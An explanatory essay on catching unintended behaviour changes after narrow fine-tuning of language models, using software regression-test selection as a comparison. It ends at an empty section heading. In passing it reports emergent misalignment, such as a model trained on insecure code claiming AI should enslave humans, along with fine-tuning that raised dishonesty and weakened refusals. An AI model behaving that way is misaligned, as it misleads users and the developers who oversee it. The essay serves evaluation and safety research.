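# Detecting unintended behaviour changes after narrow fine-tuning, and what software regression testing can teach

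## Background: why training on one task can change others

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of what it should do better. Narrow fine-tuning confines the examples to one task, topic or style, such as radiology reports or answers in a particular tone. The model usually improves at the task, but it may also start to behave differently on unrelated requests. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code, also asserted that AI should enslave humans. Commercial models have the problem too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business-skill dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to increase dishonesty.

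### What training does to the weights

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers it uses to turn input into output through multiplication and addition. The leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Training adjusts all the weights together, without developers reserving some for a particular subject or behaviour, and an answer about tax law uses many of the same weights as an answer about knitting.

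Fine-tuning moves these numbers. For each example, the training program works out which way each weight would have to shift to make the wanted response more likely, shifts it a little, and goes on to the next example. In its plainest form, supervised fine-tuning, the program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt, y for the response the developer supplies, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability the model assigns to that response. The average E runs only over the fine-tuning dataset. Two settings of the weights that do equally well on radiology reports therefore get the same L, however differently they would answer a question about divorce. Nothing in the formula favours the setting that leaves the divorce answers unchanged.

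Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A less resource-intensive alternative keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The leading kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + γBA, where γ is a constant. The shorter dimension of B and A is the adapter's rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 trains only 131,072, less than one per cent as many. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a result that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with 10,000 times fewer trained weights.

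An adapter often changes a model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on code and on mathematics, then tested it on common-sense and school-science questions. After instruction training on code, the average score was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter. After training on mathematics, a rank-256 adapter was hardly better than full fine-tuning (0.567 against 0.559). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters forget less even where both methods have learned the new task equally well, though not always. An adapter can still affect unrelated tasks, because γBA becomes part of the matrix for every input, whatever its subject. Ye and colleagues trained adapters on datasets of only about 150 examples and found that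 thousands of these datasets caused side effects.

It also matters who writes the responses. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies them, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own, a rule scores them (by checking whether a sum is right, for instance), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used both methods to train a three-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with dozens of runs under different settings. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. Their explanation is that a model trained on its own output only has to adjust the probabilities of answers it might have given anyway,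 whereas supplied answers can move it far from its original behaviour.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the same ranking of the two methods across several tasks and models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that training can harm the old task even when every supplied answer is correct, because it fits the style of the answers along with their content. However, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the versions they came from and found similar forgetting from both methods in training for reasoning. Those models differed in their data and much else, so the matched runs of Shenfeld and colleagues are better evidence about the method itself, at least for small models.

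### Why developers train narrowly

The most common reason to fine-tune a model narrowly is to adapt it to a specialist domain. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) lists medicine, finance and law as fields with their own fine-tuned models. A general model may answer many legal questions correctly and still not draft a lease the way a particular firm wants.

A developer may also want to teach a model a new skill. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, mention mathematical reasoning and jobs such as tutoring or summarising. Such training is narrow because it targets one kind of task, even though the subject matter can be anything.

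Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to correct a known fault. If a model invents court cases, for example, they might train it on a few hundred examples of the right behaviour. This is the closest equivalent in machine learning to fixing a bug, and in both cases it is easy to check only whether the fault has gone. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) notes that developers typically judge any change to a model by its intended objective, although the change can also alter the model's style, apparent personality or coherence.

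### Side effects and regressions

Off-target behaviour is whatever a model does on requests unlike those in its fine-tuning data. A side effect is any change in off-target behaviour that fine-tuning causes, whether good, bad or neutral. Ye and colleagues use the term only for unexpected and undesired changes, but the wider sense suits testing better, since a tester has to find a change before anyone can decide whether it is welcome. Some side effects are welcome. For example, Harmon and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions also raised their mathematics scores, probably because the models became better at using what they had already learned.

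A behavioural regression is unwanted behaviour that the previous version of the model did not show, or showed less often. For example, a model that has always flattered its users has a fault, but it has regressed only if it flatters them more than it did before the update.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) puts the comparison into symbols. Let B(M) be a measurement of some behaviour in model M, such as the share of medical questions it answers correctly. A behavioural shift has occurred between one version and the next when

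‖B(M_new) − B(M_old)‖ > ε

where ε is a threshold that depends on the measurement and on the use of the model. A rise of half a percentage point in rude replies may be tolerable in a coding tool and intolerable in a service for bereaved families. The formula also shows what a tester must already have: a measurement B for the behaviour in question. Nobody can compute the difference for a behaviour that nobody thought to measure. And a shift becomes a regression only when somebody judges its direction to be bad.

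### Forgetting, weaker refusals and new tendencies

People often speak of fine-tuning "breaking" a model, which runs together several different failures.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old ability. For example, a model fine-tuned to write hospital discharge summaries might lose its ability to translate letters from Portuguese. Researchers have studied the problem in neural networks since McCloskey and Cohen's work in 1989. The usual explanation is that training on the new data overwrites weights that the earlier task needed (*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025). A common remedy is to mix some of the original training data back in, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that this is rarely possible because companies keep most of that data private.

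Average scores are a poor measure of forgetting, because a model that loses ten questions in a hundred and gains ten others keeps the same average. Harmon and colleagues instead counted each question that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it. They also subtracted the forgetting that guessing alone would produce, since two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show "forgetting" on a quarter of them. Across 12 benchmarks, they found low to moderate forgetting in most current training, well below what the older literature would suggest, with worse losses in questions about culture and general knowledge. The models may still know some of what was counted as forgotten. When asked who was president, a model specialised for code sometimes added code to its answer, which made the answer hard to extract and score.

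A second failure is weakened refusal. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse certain requests, and later fine-tuning can undo some of this training. For example, a model that declined to explain how to forge a payslip might do so after a bank fine-tunes it on thousands of courteous, helpful replies to customers. The model has lost no ability, since it could always have produced the instructions. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as established that seemingly benign data can do this kind of damage.

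The remaining failure is a new, unwanted tendency in how the model answers harmless requests. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a model on cheerful hotel descriptions. A user then asks whether to see a doctor about two days of chest pain, and the model cheerfully replies that it is surely nothing. The model had no reason to refuse the question, and it may still score perfectly on a medical exam, but it now offers reassurance even when a symptom could be serious.

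Overwriting does not explain this last case very well. Askin and colleagues point instead to generalisation, a model's capacity to apply a pattern learned in one setting to others. Language models are useful largely because they generalise, so developers would hardly want to remove this capacity, even though it spreads bad patterns as well as good ones.

It is useful to keep these failures separate because a model can have one without the others. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models typically still refused harmful requests, while models they had trained to comply with such requests showed no comparable misbehaviour elsewhere. A developer who reran only the refusal tests would have passed the insecure-code models. Testers can detect forgetting with questions that have known answers, and weakened refusal with a list of requests the model should decline. They may have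 no such list for a new tendency, because they do not know what to ask. The benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used mostly test for forgetting, so their reassuring result about reinforcement learning provides little evidence about the other two failures.

### Deciding what to rerun

A developer could in principle rerun every available test after each round of fine-tuning, but this would take a lot of computing time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a public catalogue of ready-made tests, has more than 60 entries under coding alone. Four of these (APPS, LiveCodeBench-Pro, BigCodeBench and DS-1000) contain 8,544 problems between them, and a problem may need many attempts because a model's answers vary. Biderman and colleagues had each model write 50 solutions to each of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, or 8,200 programs for a single score. Other tests have few tasks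 but take a long time to run. RExBench has an AI agent extend a piece of published research, and even the reference solution to one of its two tasks takes about two and a half hours to run on a specialised processor.

Open-ended behaviour takes even more work to check, because a person or a model has to read the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes one such check before release. The part on misaligned behaviour alone required tens or hundreds of thousands of generated transcripts, of which experts read hundreds or thousands, and over a hundred hours of expert time. That much work is reasonable for a major release, but not feasible for a small team that has added 150 examples to stop a model from inventing court cases and wants to ship it within a few days.

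The team has thousands of tests it could run on a small change, and only a few days to run them. The catalogue already offers some shortened tests, such as a 30-task version of the 200-task FeatureBench, but those 30 tasks were chosen to preserve the ranking of different models. They may still leave out the tasks on which the model does worse after this week's change. The team needs to choose tests based on the change itself. This is hard because, as Ye and colleagues observe, nothing in such data marks it as risky, and there are too many possible side effects to check.

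Software engineers have faced the same decision for decades. When a programmer changes a few lines in a large program whose full set of tests takes all night, they have to work out which tests the change could affect. Engineers have developed precise methods for this, some with guarantees, but there is reason to be cautious about applying all of them to AI. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), which draws on the maintenance of a large public collection of AI tests, concludes that evaluating AI takes specialised infrastructure and statistical rigour beyond ordinary software practice. How much of the engineers' method carries over to a system whose parts nobody wrote by hand, and how far from the training data do the changes in behaviour reach?

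## How software engineers decide what to retest after a change

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to a program, to check that whatever worked before still works. The simplest policy, retest-all, is to run every test again, but most of that effort is usually wasted. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a study of 13,961 sets of changes to open-source software in which only about 8 to 17 per cent of the tests were relevant to a typical change. The difficulty is knowing in advance which tests are relevant.

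### The selection problem

In 1997 Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, stated the problem in a form that researchers still use. Let P be a program, P′ the changed version, and T the test suite (the collection of tests) that programmers wrote for P. Each test t has an input and a correct output, which the program's specification lays down. Write P′(t) for the output that the changed program actually gives, and S′(t) for the output it should give. Regression-test selection is the choice of a subset T′ of T to run on P′. The selection is safe if it includes every test that would fail:

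{t ∈ T : P′(t) ≠ S′(t)} ⊆ T′

Retest-all is safe by this definition, so a useful method also needs precision, the extent to which it leaves out tests that cannot reveal a fault. Later researchers usually define both properties in terms of affected tests, those whose results the change could alter. In *Comparing and Combining Analysis-Based and Learning-Based Regression Test Selection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) call a method safe if it selects all the affected tests and precise if it selects only those. An affected test may still pass, but any test that the change causes to fail is affected, so a method that is safe in this sense also catches every such failure.

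No method can be both safe and perfectly precise for all programs, because predicting which tests will fail is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can do it correctly in every case. Safe methods therefore err towards selecting too many tests.

Safety is also defined relative to the existing test suite. If nobody has written a test for an order with a negative quantity, both a safe selection and retest-all will miss a fault in how the program handles such an order.

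### Six tests for a small shop

Suppose an online shop runs on a program with three functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). `subtotal` adds up the basket, `delivery` works out the postage, and `refund` works out how much to pay back. A programmer runs six tests once and records which functions each test uses.

| Test | `subtotal` | `delivery` | `refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two items in the basket | yes | | |
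| 2. Empty basket | yes | | |
| 3. Order with ordinary postage | yes | yes | |
| 4. Free postage above £50 | yes | yes | |
| 5. Refund of a fixed amount | | | yes |
| 6. Refund of half an order | yes | | yes |

The programmer now rewrites `delivery`. Only tests 3 and 4 use it, so T′ = {3, 4}, and the other four tests can be run later. A change to `subtotal` would have required rerunning five tests.

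All three functions also round their results to the number of decimal places given by a shared global setting, `DECIMALS`. To sell in yen, the programmer changes it from 2 to 0. This edit alters one character but selects all six tests, because every test uses a function that reads the setting. The new version of `delivery` may have forty new lines, yet it selects fewer tests, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it can affect. A language model's weights are more like `DECIMALS` than `delivery`, because every answer depends on them.

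The table has no column for `DECIMALS`. If `DECIMALS` changed, a tool that compared only the three functions would find them unchanged and select no tests, which would be unsafe. A selection method can miss tests that need rerunning if its record of what each test depends on is incomplete.

The table is also rather coarse. Suppose the edit to `delivery` affected only parcels above 20 kilograms, and neither test 3 nor test 4 includes one. The edit cannot affect either test, but the table still selects both. A record of individual lines would select none, which would show the programmer that the shop has no test for heavy parcels. Rothermel and Harrold treat finding such gaps as a separate problem from selection, because it calls for new tests.

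### Comparing two versions statement by statement

Rothermel and Harrold keep their record at this finer level. They represent a program as a control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and an arrow wherever execution can pass from one statement to the next. An "if" statement has two outgoing arrows, one for true and one for false. Their method then works as follows:

1. Before the change, run every test on P and record which arrows it follows.
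2. After the change, draw the graph of P′.
3. Start at the entry point of both graphs and move through them in parallel, taking matching arrows.
4. Compare the text of the next statement in P with the text of the next statement in P′. If they are the same, continue.
5. If they differ, add to T′ every test that followed that arrow in P, and go no further along this path.

Their example is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file and returns an error if it finds a negative number. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer then adds a statement to the branch that handles negative numbers and mistakenly deletes a statement from the branch that handles valid numbers. The comparison finds that only the −1 test reaches the addition and only the 1, 2, 3 test reaches the deletion. It selects these two tests and omits the empty file,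 which reaches neither branch. Many earlier methods would have missed one of the two selected tests.

The proof of safety rests on a simple observation. If a test executes exactly the same statements in P′ as in P, in the same order and under the same conditions, it must give the same output, and that output was correct before. Such a test cannot fail. Every failing test must therefore execute a different sequence of statements, and the method selects all the tests that do:

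failing tests ⊆ tests whose execution changes ⊆ T′

This only holds under three assumptions. P must have finished and given the correct output on every test in T. The expected outputs must also be correct for P′, so the programmer has to remove obsolete tests first. Finally, nothing except the code may differ between the two rounds of testing, a condition that Rothermel and Harrold call controlled regression testing. The operating system, the stored data and the clock must therefore be the same in both rounds, and chance must not affect the output, because a program that draws random numbers can give a new answer even when its code hasn't changed.

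Changes to variable declarations need special treatment because they can break code whose text hasn't changed. For example, if a programmer halves the storage for a number from 16 bytes to 8, a calculation that uses it may go wrong. Rothermel and Harrold deal with this by placing declarations at the start of each procedure's graph, so that a change to one selects every test that enters the procedure. This is safe, but it can select many tests that never use the number.

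How much work the method saves depends on the program. On seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, it selected 55.6 per cent of the tests on average, and on one of them 93.6 per cent. On part of an internet game called Empire, with 49,316 lines, 1,035 tests and five real revisions, it selected only 4.8 per cent and cut total testing time by between 82 and 93 per cent. The authors conclude that large programs benefit more, but one large program, with tests they wrote themselves, is weak evidence. The game's structure may matter more than its size. It waits for a command and then calls the routine for that command, so a test of one command never reaches most of the code for the others.

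### Tracking files

Recording every arrow is slow for a large program. Ekstazi, a tool for the programming language Java, records only which class files each test uses as it runs. Java programmers group their functions into classes, and the compiler turns each class into its own file. Ekstazi also stores a checksum of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes when they do. After an edit, it recomputes the checksums and reruns every test that used a changed file, along with any new tests. STARTS, a related tool, works out the dependencies by reading the code without running it.

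These tools give up precision for speed. If `subtotal`, `delivery` and `refund` were in one class, Ekstazi would select all six tests after an edit to any of them. A more exact analysis can take longer than running all the tests, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes*. In *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET*, Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017) adapted Ekstazi to Microsoft's .NET platform. On one Microsoft project, the adapted tool still cut testing time by 65.26 per cent, on top of what the company's build system already saved by skipping unchanged modules.

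Liu and colleagues then recovered some of the lost precision. They read 250 revisions of five Java projects and listed kinds of edit that cannot alter a test's result, or can do so only under conditions that a tool can check. For example, Ekstazi had unnecessarily rerun eight groups of tests after an edit that added a function no existing code called. With rules for these kinds of edit, Ekstazi selected 41.7 per cent fewer tests across 1,150 versions of 23 projects, with no loss of safety.

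File tracking works much less well in Python, the main language of AI research. When a program imports one file, Python may automatically run several others, so a test can depend on files unrelated to its purpose. Wang and colleagues built a safe version of Ekstazi for Python and compared it with two other tools on 500 commits (saved sets of changes) from ten projects. They report that it skipped only about 7 per cent of the test files. BabelRTS, an existing tool that also tracks files, skipped about 28 per cent, but it selected all the affected tests on only 76.6 per cent of commits.

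Their own tool, NameRTS, links every name in the code to everything defined under that name, including functions, classes and global variables. It selects a test if a chain of these links leads from the test to a changed item. Two functions may share a name by coincidence, so chains can lead to unrelated code, and the tool cuts some of them based on a record of what the test used in earlier runs. It skipped 69.9 per cent of test files and selected all the affected tests on 498 of the 500 commits. The cuts mean that NameRTS is not strictly safe, so the case for trusting it rests on this measured success rate rather than on a proof like Rothermel and Harrold's.

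### Change-impact analysis

Test selection is one use of change-impact analysis, which the software engineers Shawn Bohner and Robert Arnold defined in 1996 as identifying the potential consequences of a change, or estimating what a programmer must modify to make it. The parts of a program that a change affects are its impact set. Programmers have several methods for estimating this set, and the methods differ mainly in what they miss.

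A call graph shows which functions call which others. Suppose the shop also has a `checkout` function that calls `delivery`. An engineer can follow the calls backwards from `delivery` to `checkout`, then to whatever calls `checkout`, and so on. The resulting set of functions is often too large, because `checkout` may call `delivery` only for goods that need posting. It can also be too small if the tool that draws the graph misses some calls. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison on 50 Python projects, in which a leading tool that reads code without running it failed on 11 of them. On the other 39, it found only 49 per cent of the calls that occurred when the programs ran.

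A program slice follows data between individual statements. A forward slice contains everything that a given statement could influence, and a backward slice contains everything that could influence it. If a programmer changes the line that calculates postage, the forward slice includes the total on the receipt but not the customer's address, even if the same function prints both. Slices can therefore be more exact than call graphs, though they take more computation.

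Execution traces record what a program did on particular inputs. They include only paths that the program took, but they miss code that runs only on inputs nobody tried. For example, an impact set based on traces of last week's orders would omit the code for gift vouchers if no customer used one that week.

Impact analysis can also work backwards, from a failing test to the edits that might have caused the failure. Chianti, a Java tool that Xiaoxia Ren and colleagues presented in 2004, first splits the difference between two versions into small atomic changes, such as a new function or an altered function body. It then uses the call graph of each test to find which tests the edits could affect, and which atomic changes could affect each of those tests. When Ren and colleagues applied it to a year of changes to a program called Daikon, 52 per cent of the tests were affected on average, so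 Chianti would have let engineers skip about half the tests. It was more useful for diagnosis, because only about 4 per cent of the atomic changes could affect any one of the affected tests, and the rest could be ruled out as causes of its failure.

Suppose the shop's programmer edits all three functions at once and test 5 fails. Test 5 uses only `refund`, so the other two edits cannot be responsible. This reasoning requires separable edits and tests that use only some of them, so it is hard to apply when tracing a model's failure to particular training examples.

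### Ordering tests and running fewer of them

Prioritisation puts the tests in order, so that those most likely to fail run first. It discards nothing, so it is useful when a team will eventually run the whole suite but wants early warning, or when time may run out at an unknown point. A common measure of the order's quality is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests and m faults,

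APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TF_m)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

where TF_i is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. If only test 4 of the shop's six tests reveals a fault, running it first gives an APFD of 0.92 and running it last gives 0.08.

Minimisation looks for the smallest set of tests that still exercises every changed part. After the edit to `delivery`, it would keep either test 3 or test 4, since each uses the function. But if it keeps test 3 and the mistake is in the rule for free postage, test 3 will pass and the programmer won't see the failure that test 4 would have shown.

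A test can run faulty code without exposing the fault, so reaching a change with a test is not enough to check it. Rothermel and Harrold found real cases of this in the small C programs. In one faulty version of the program `replace`, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests reached the changed code, but only three revealed the fault. A method that picked one of the 4,658 at random would have had a 0.064 per cent chance of finding it, whereas safe selection includes all three. In another version, 302 of the 1,012 tests that reached the change revealed the fault, so a random pick would have succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time. The researchers who planted these faults excluded any that were very easy to detect, so typical odds may be better.

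### Predicting which tests will fail

By 2018, safe selection required too many test runs at Facebook. The company kept most of its code in one very large repository, where many products relied on the same basic libraries. *Predictive test selection*, an article by Facebook engineers, reports that selecting every test that depended on a change, directly or through other code, meant running as many as a quarter of all available tests for each change to the mobile apps. Most of these tests had no realistic chance of failing.

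Facebook's engineers therefore chose tests by how likely they were to fail, not just by whether the change could affect them. They collected past code changes and the test results that followed, then described each pair of change and test by features such as how often the test had failed recently and how far it was from the changed files in the dependency graph. They used this data to train a set of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. When an engineer submits a change, the system finds all the dependent tests, estimates how likely each is to fail, and runs the likeliest. Facebook retrains the system regularly because the code keeps changing.

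After more than a year in use, the system ran about a third of the dependent tests and caught over 99.9 per cent of regressions before other engineers could see them. It also doubled the efficiency of the testing infrastructure.

The 99.9 per cent refers to faulty changes, and a change counts as caught if at least one failing test runs. For individual test failures, the figure in the engineers' paper, *Predictive Test Selection* (2018), is 95 per cent. If F_d is the set of tests that fail after change d, and T′_d is the set that the system selects, the two measures are

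change recall = (number of changes where T′_d contains a test from F_d) / (number of changes where F_d is not empty)

test recall = Σ|T′_d ∩ F_d| / Σ|F_d|

Suppose a change breaks 20 tests and the system runs only one of them. By change recall this is a complete success, but test recall for that change is 5 per cent. Change recall is a reasonable target for Facebook because one failure is enough to make a programmer look for the bug. It would be a poor target for someone who needed a list of everything that had gone wrong.

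Facebook gave up the guarantee in return for these savings. Rothermel and Harrold's theorem covers every edit that meets its assumptions, including edits unlike any that came before. The 99.9 per cent success rate is an average over past changes, and predictions may be less accurate for an unusual change. Facebook could accept this because it still ran all the tests every few hours and tested changes exhaustively before releasing them to users. Failures that the predictions missed were therefore usually found later.

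The method also needs a long history of changes with known results. *Predictive Test Selection* (Aichmann, 2025), a thesis, repeats Facebook's study on open-source software, using about 1.3 million records from 12 Java projects. The trained system predicted failures well and outperformed STARTS at suitable settings, which supports the general approach. However, Aichmann found the scores suspiciously high. The most informative feature was the project's name, so the system may partly have learned which projects had many failing tests, and that knowledge would be useless for a new project.

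Many companies lack such a history. Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, report that some store test results for only a week or two. Their data from the car maker BMW covered 90 days and about 34,000 commits, but only 613 test failures. They instead trained their system on whether programmers had edited a test in the same commit as the code. If people often change a test together with `delivery`, it probably concerns delivery. Across BMW and two other large projects, this approach achieved an APFD of 0.88, meaning that the average fault appeared about 12 per cent of the way through the tests. It nearly matched systems trained on real failures.

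Zhang and colleagues produced the missing failures by making small deliberate errors in ten Java projects, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and recording which tests failed. They then used the trained system to remove unpromising tests from Ekstazi's selection. This cut the selection by 25.34 per cent on average and kept every failing test in their evaluation. As with Facebook's figures, the result comes only from the changes they tried, so the system could still remove a failing test after a different change.

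### Flaky tests and hidden dependencies

Ordinary software does not always meet the assumptions behind safe selection. Some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass and fail on the same version of the code. Aichmann lists common causes, including code that does not wait for a slow operation to finish, threads that run in an unpredictable order, network trouble and random numbers. Jungwirth and colleagues cite reports that flaky tests cause up to 84 per cent of the changes from pass to fail at Google, and 99 per cent of those in its Chrome browser. They also examined 1,065 test failures in JabRef, a reference manager, and found that over 90 per cent were flaky.

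With rates like these, a failure after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Flakiness can also make the record of dependencies incomplete, because Ekstazi records what a test used on one run, and the test may follow a different path through the code on the next. A system trained on past failures may learn to predict which tests are flaky, which is a further problem.

The usual remedy for flaky tests is to run a failed test again. Facebook retried failed tests repeatedly while collecting training data and counted only consistent failures as regressions. If a flaky test fails one time in ten, and the runs are independent, it will fail three times in a row only once in a thousand. But the same rule would discard a real regression that appeared in one run out of ten. Filtering by reruns can also cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Jungwirth and colleagues. Aichmann found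 no flaky tests in the open-source data, so the replication did not test this part of Facebook's method.

Hidden dependencies are the other main weakness. Some Java programs use reflection, which lets them choose a piece of code by name while running. STARTS analyses the code before it runs, so it can miss such a link and omit an affected test, although Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this rare in practice. Ekstazi monitors the program as it runs and records the link. But both tools look for changes only in compiled code, so neither would detect a change to the shop's postage rates in a database.

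Tests can also depend on one another. Suppose test 2 requires an empty basket and passes only because an earlier test clears the basket when it finishes. If a selection includes test 2 but not the earlier test, test 2 will fail even though the program is correct.

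## Whether a change to a neural network can be confined

Safe selection saves work only when some tests cannot reach the change, as four of the shop's six tests could not reach `delivery`. To make the same saving with a fine-tuned model, a tester would need requests that the changed weights cannot affect. There is a short argument that no such requests exist:

1. A safe selection can leave out a test only if the changed element cannot affect its result.
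2. In a dense network, almost every weight takes part in every answer.
3. Fine-tuning changes weights that the network uses on every request.
4. Therefore, no test can safely be left out.

A dense network sends every input through all its layers and uses almost all its weights. One small exception is the table where a language model first looks up each token. The table has one row per token, and the model reads only the rows for tokens that occur in the text.

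The conclusion is that a change could affect any of the network's answers. Most may stay the same, but nobody can know in advance which ones, so the only safe selection is retest-all, which reruns every test. A dependency table like the shop's would have "yes" in every cell. The first premise follows from the definition of safety, so any objection to the argument has to dispute one of the claims about networks and fine-tuning.

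### "Changing anything changes everything"

Engineers met this problem well before modern language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described it in working systems at Google and called it the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, postcode and age. If surveyors start to measure floor area differently and the company retrains the model, it may also come to rely more on the postcode, although nothing about postcodes has changed. The paper extends the principle to learning settings, sampling methods and the choice of training data.

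This rule of thumb comes from experience, and Sculley and colleagues say only that everything else "may" change. They explain that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot write down the wanted behaviour as rules. Ordinary software has boundaries because each part has a specified job, and a programmer can rewrite a part freely as long as it still does that job. The parts of a learned model have no such specification. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping models separate where a problem divides naturally, or monitoring predictions for changes as they happen, with separate measurements for different slices of the data.

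Separate models can still interfere with each other. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one model's output is another's input. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes a model better at its own task but makes some later model in the chain worse, even after engineers retrain that later model. In one of their examples, a model learns to tell cats from dogs by turning each photograph into a list of numbers. An improved version might give all dogs nearly the same numbers, which is ideal for its own task. But another model that uses those numbers to identify breeds would then lack the information it needs, and retraining could not restore it. They also produced such failures in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

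When separate models are linked by known connections, an engineer can list which ones depend on the model being updated. A single language model has no such known connections between, say, tax law and knitting, so there is no equivalent list of what fine-tuning on one topic could affect.

### Limiting which weights change

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers even when it moves most weights very little. No user will notice if the probability of the word "yes" falls from 0.9000 to 0.8999. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, and a different word early in an answer can alter everything after it, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

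The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use a standard approximation for the harm that a small weight change Δθ does to a skill:

harm ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers on that skill's prompts change when the weights move in each direction. Suppose the sensitivity is 10,000 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of length 0.01 causes harm of 0.5 in the first direction and a millionth of that in the second. Real models seem to be this uneven. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3 per cent had a negligible effect.

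A developer could instead freeze most of the layers and train only the last few. The early layers then compute exactly what they did before, but every answer still passes through the trained layers, so any answer can change. Freezing the last layers and training the early ones doesn't confine the change either, because the frozen layers then receive different inputs.

Low-rank adapters, which add γBA to a weight matrix W, have the same limitation even at rank 1. At that rank, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so for an input x the adapter adds γb(a · x) to the layer's usual output Wx. This addition is hardly ever exactly zero for an ordinary input, so the adapter affects practically every request. The effect can be serious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which a single rank-1 adapter produced *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears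 after training on narrowly flawed data.

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain parallel blocks called experts and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If a developer trained one expert and froze everything else, a request whose tokens never reached that expert would get exactly the old answer. A tester could skip that request, just as the shop's programmer could skip the refund tests.

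In practice this is hard to exploit. Every token also passes through shared parts, such as the attention layers that carry information between tokens, and fine-tuning usually changes those as well. Even if fine-tuning changed only the experts, an answer contains many tokens, and any of them could use a changed expert. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, each token uses eight, and the router picks them at random. A single token has a 7 in 8 chance of missing a given expert, but the chance that all 200 tokens of an answer miss it is about 2.5 in a trillion. Real routers don't pick at random, so answers on a whole subject may never use some experts. A tester would have to record which experts each test used, and the record could be wrong for the next run, since the model may word its answer differently and use other experts.

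All these methods limit which weights change. None of them, as developers normally use them, limits which behaviours change.

### Switching an adapter off

An adapter confines a change to certain requests if the developer keeps it separate from the original weights and loads it only for those requests. With the adapter off, the layer computes Wx using the original weights W. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses this during training to compare the model with its version before fine-tuning, by running it a second time with the adapter disabled.

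Suppose a law firm trains an adapter for drafting leases, and its software loads the adapter only when someone clicks "New lease". The general chat window still uses the old model, without the changed weights, so the third premise of the argument is false here. As long as nothing else has changed, the firm can skip its tests of the chat window, and this selection of tests is safe in Rothermel and Harrold's sense.

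The guarantee is easy to lose. Developers sometimes merge an adapter into the original matrix to save computing time, which changes the matrix for every user. The firm might also replace the button with a second model that predicts whether a message concerns a lease. Some of its predictions will be wrong, so it needs its own tests.

A conversation can also create a hidden dependency on the adapter. If a client drafts a lease with the adapter on and then asks a general question with it off in the same conversation, the original model's input includes text that the adapted model wrote, so its output can change even though its weights have not.

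The adapter also affects every request that loads it, including those outside its intended task. Someone drafting a lease might ask in passing whether to report a tenant's threats to the police, and the adapter will influence the answer. Switching therefore helps most when a narrow tool has its own interface. It doesn't help a developer who wants to correct a fault everywhere, such as inventing court cases, because every request then has to use the corrected weights.

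### How one training step changes other answers

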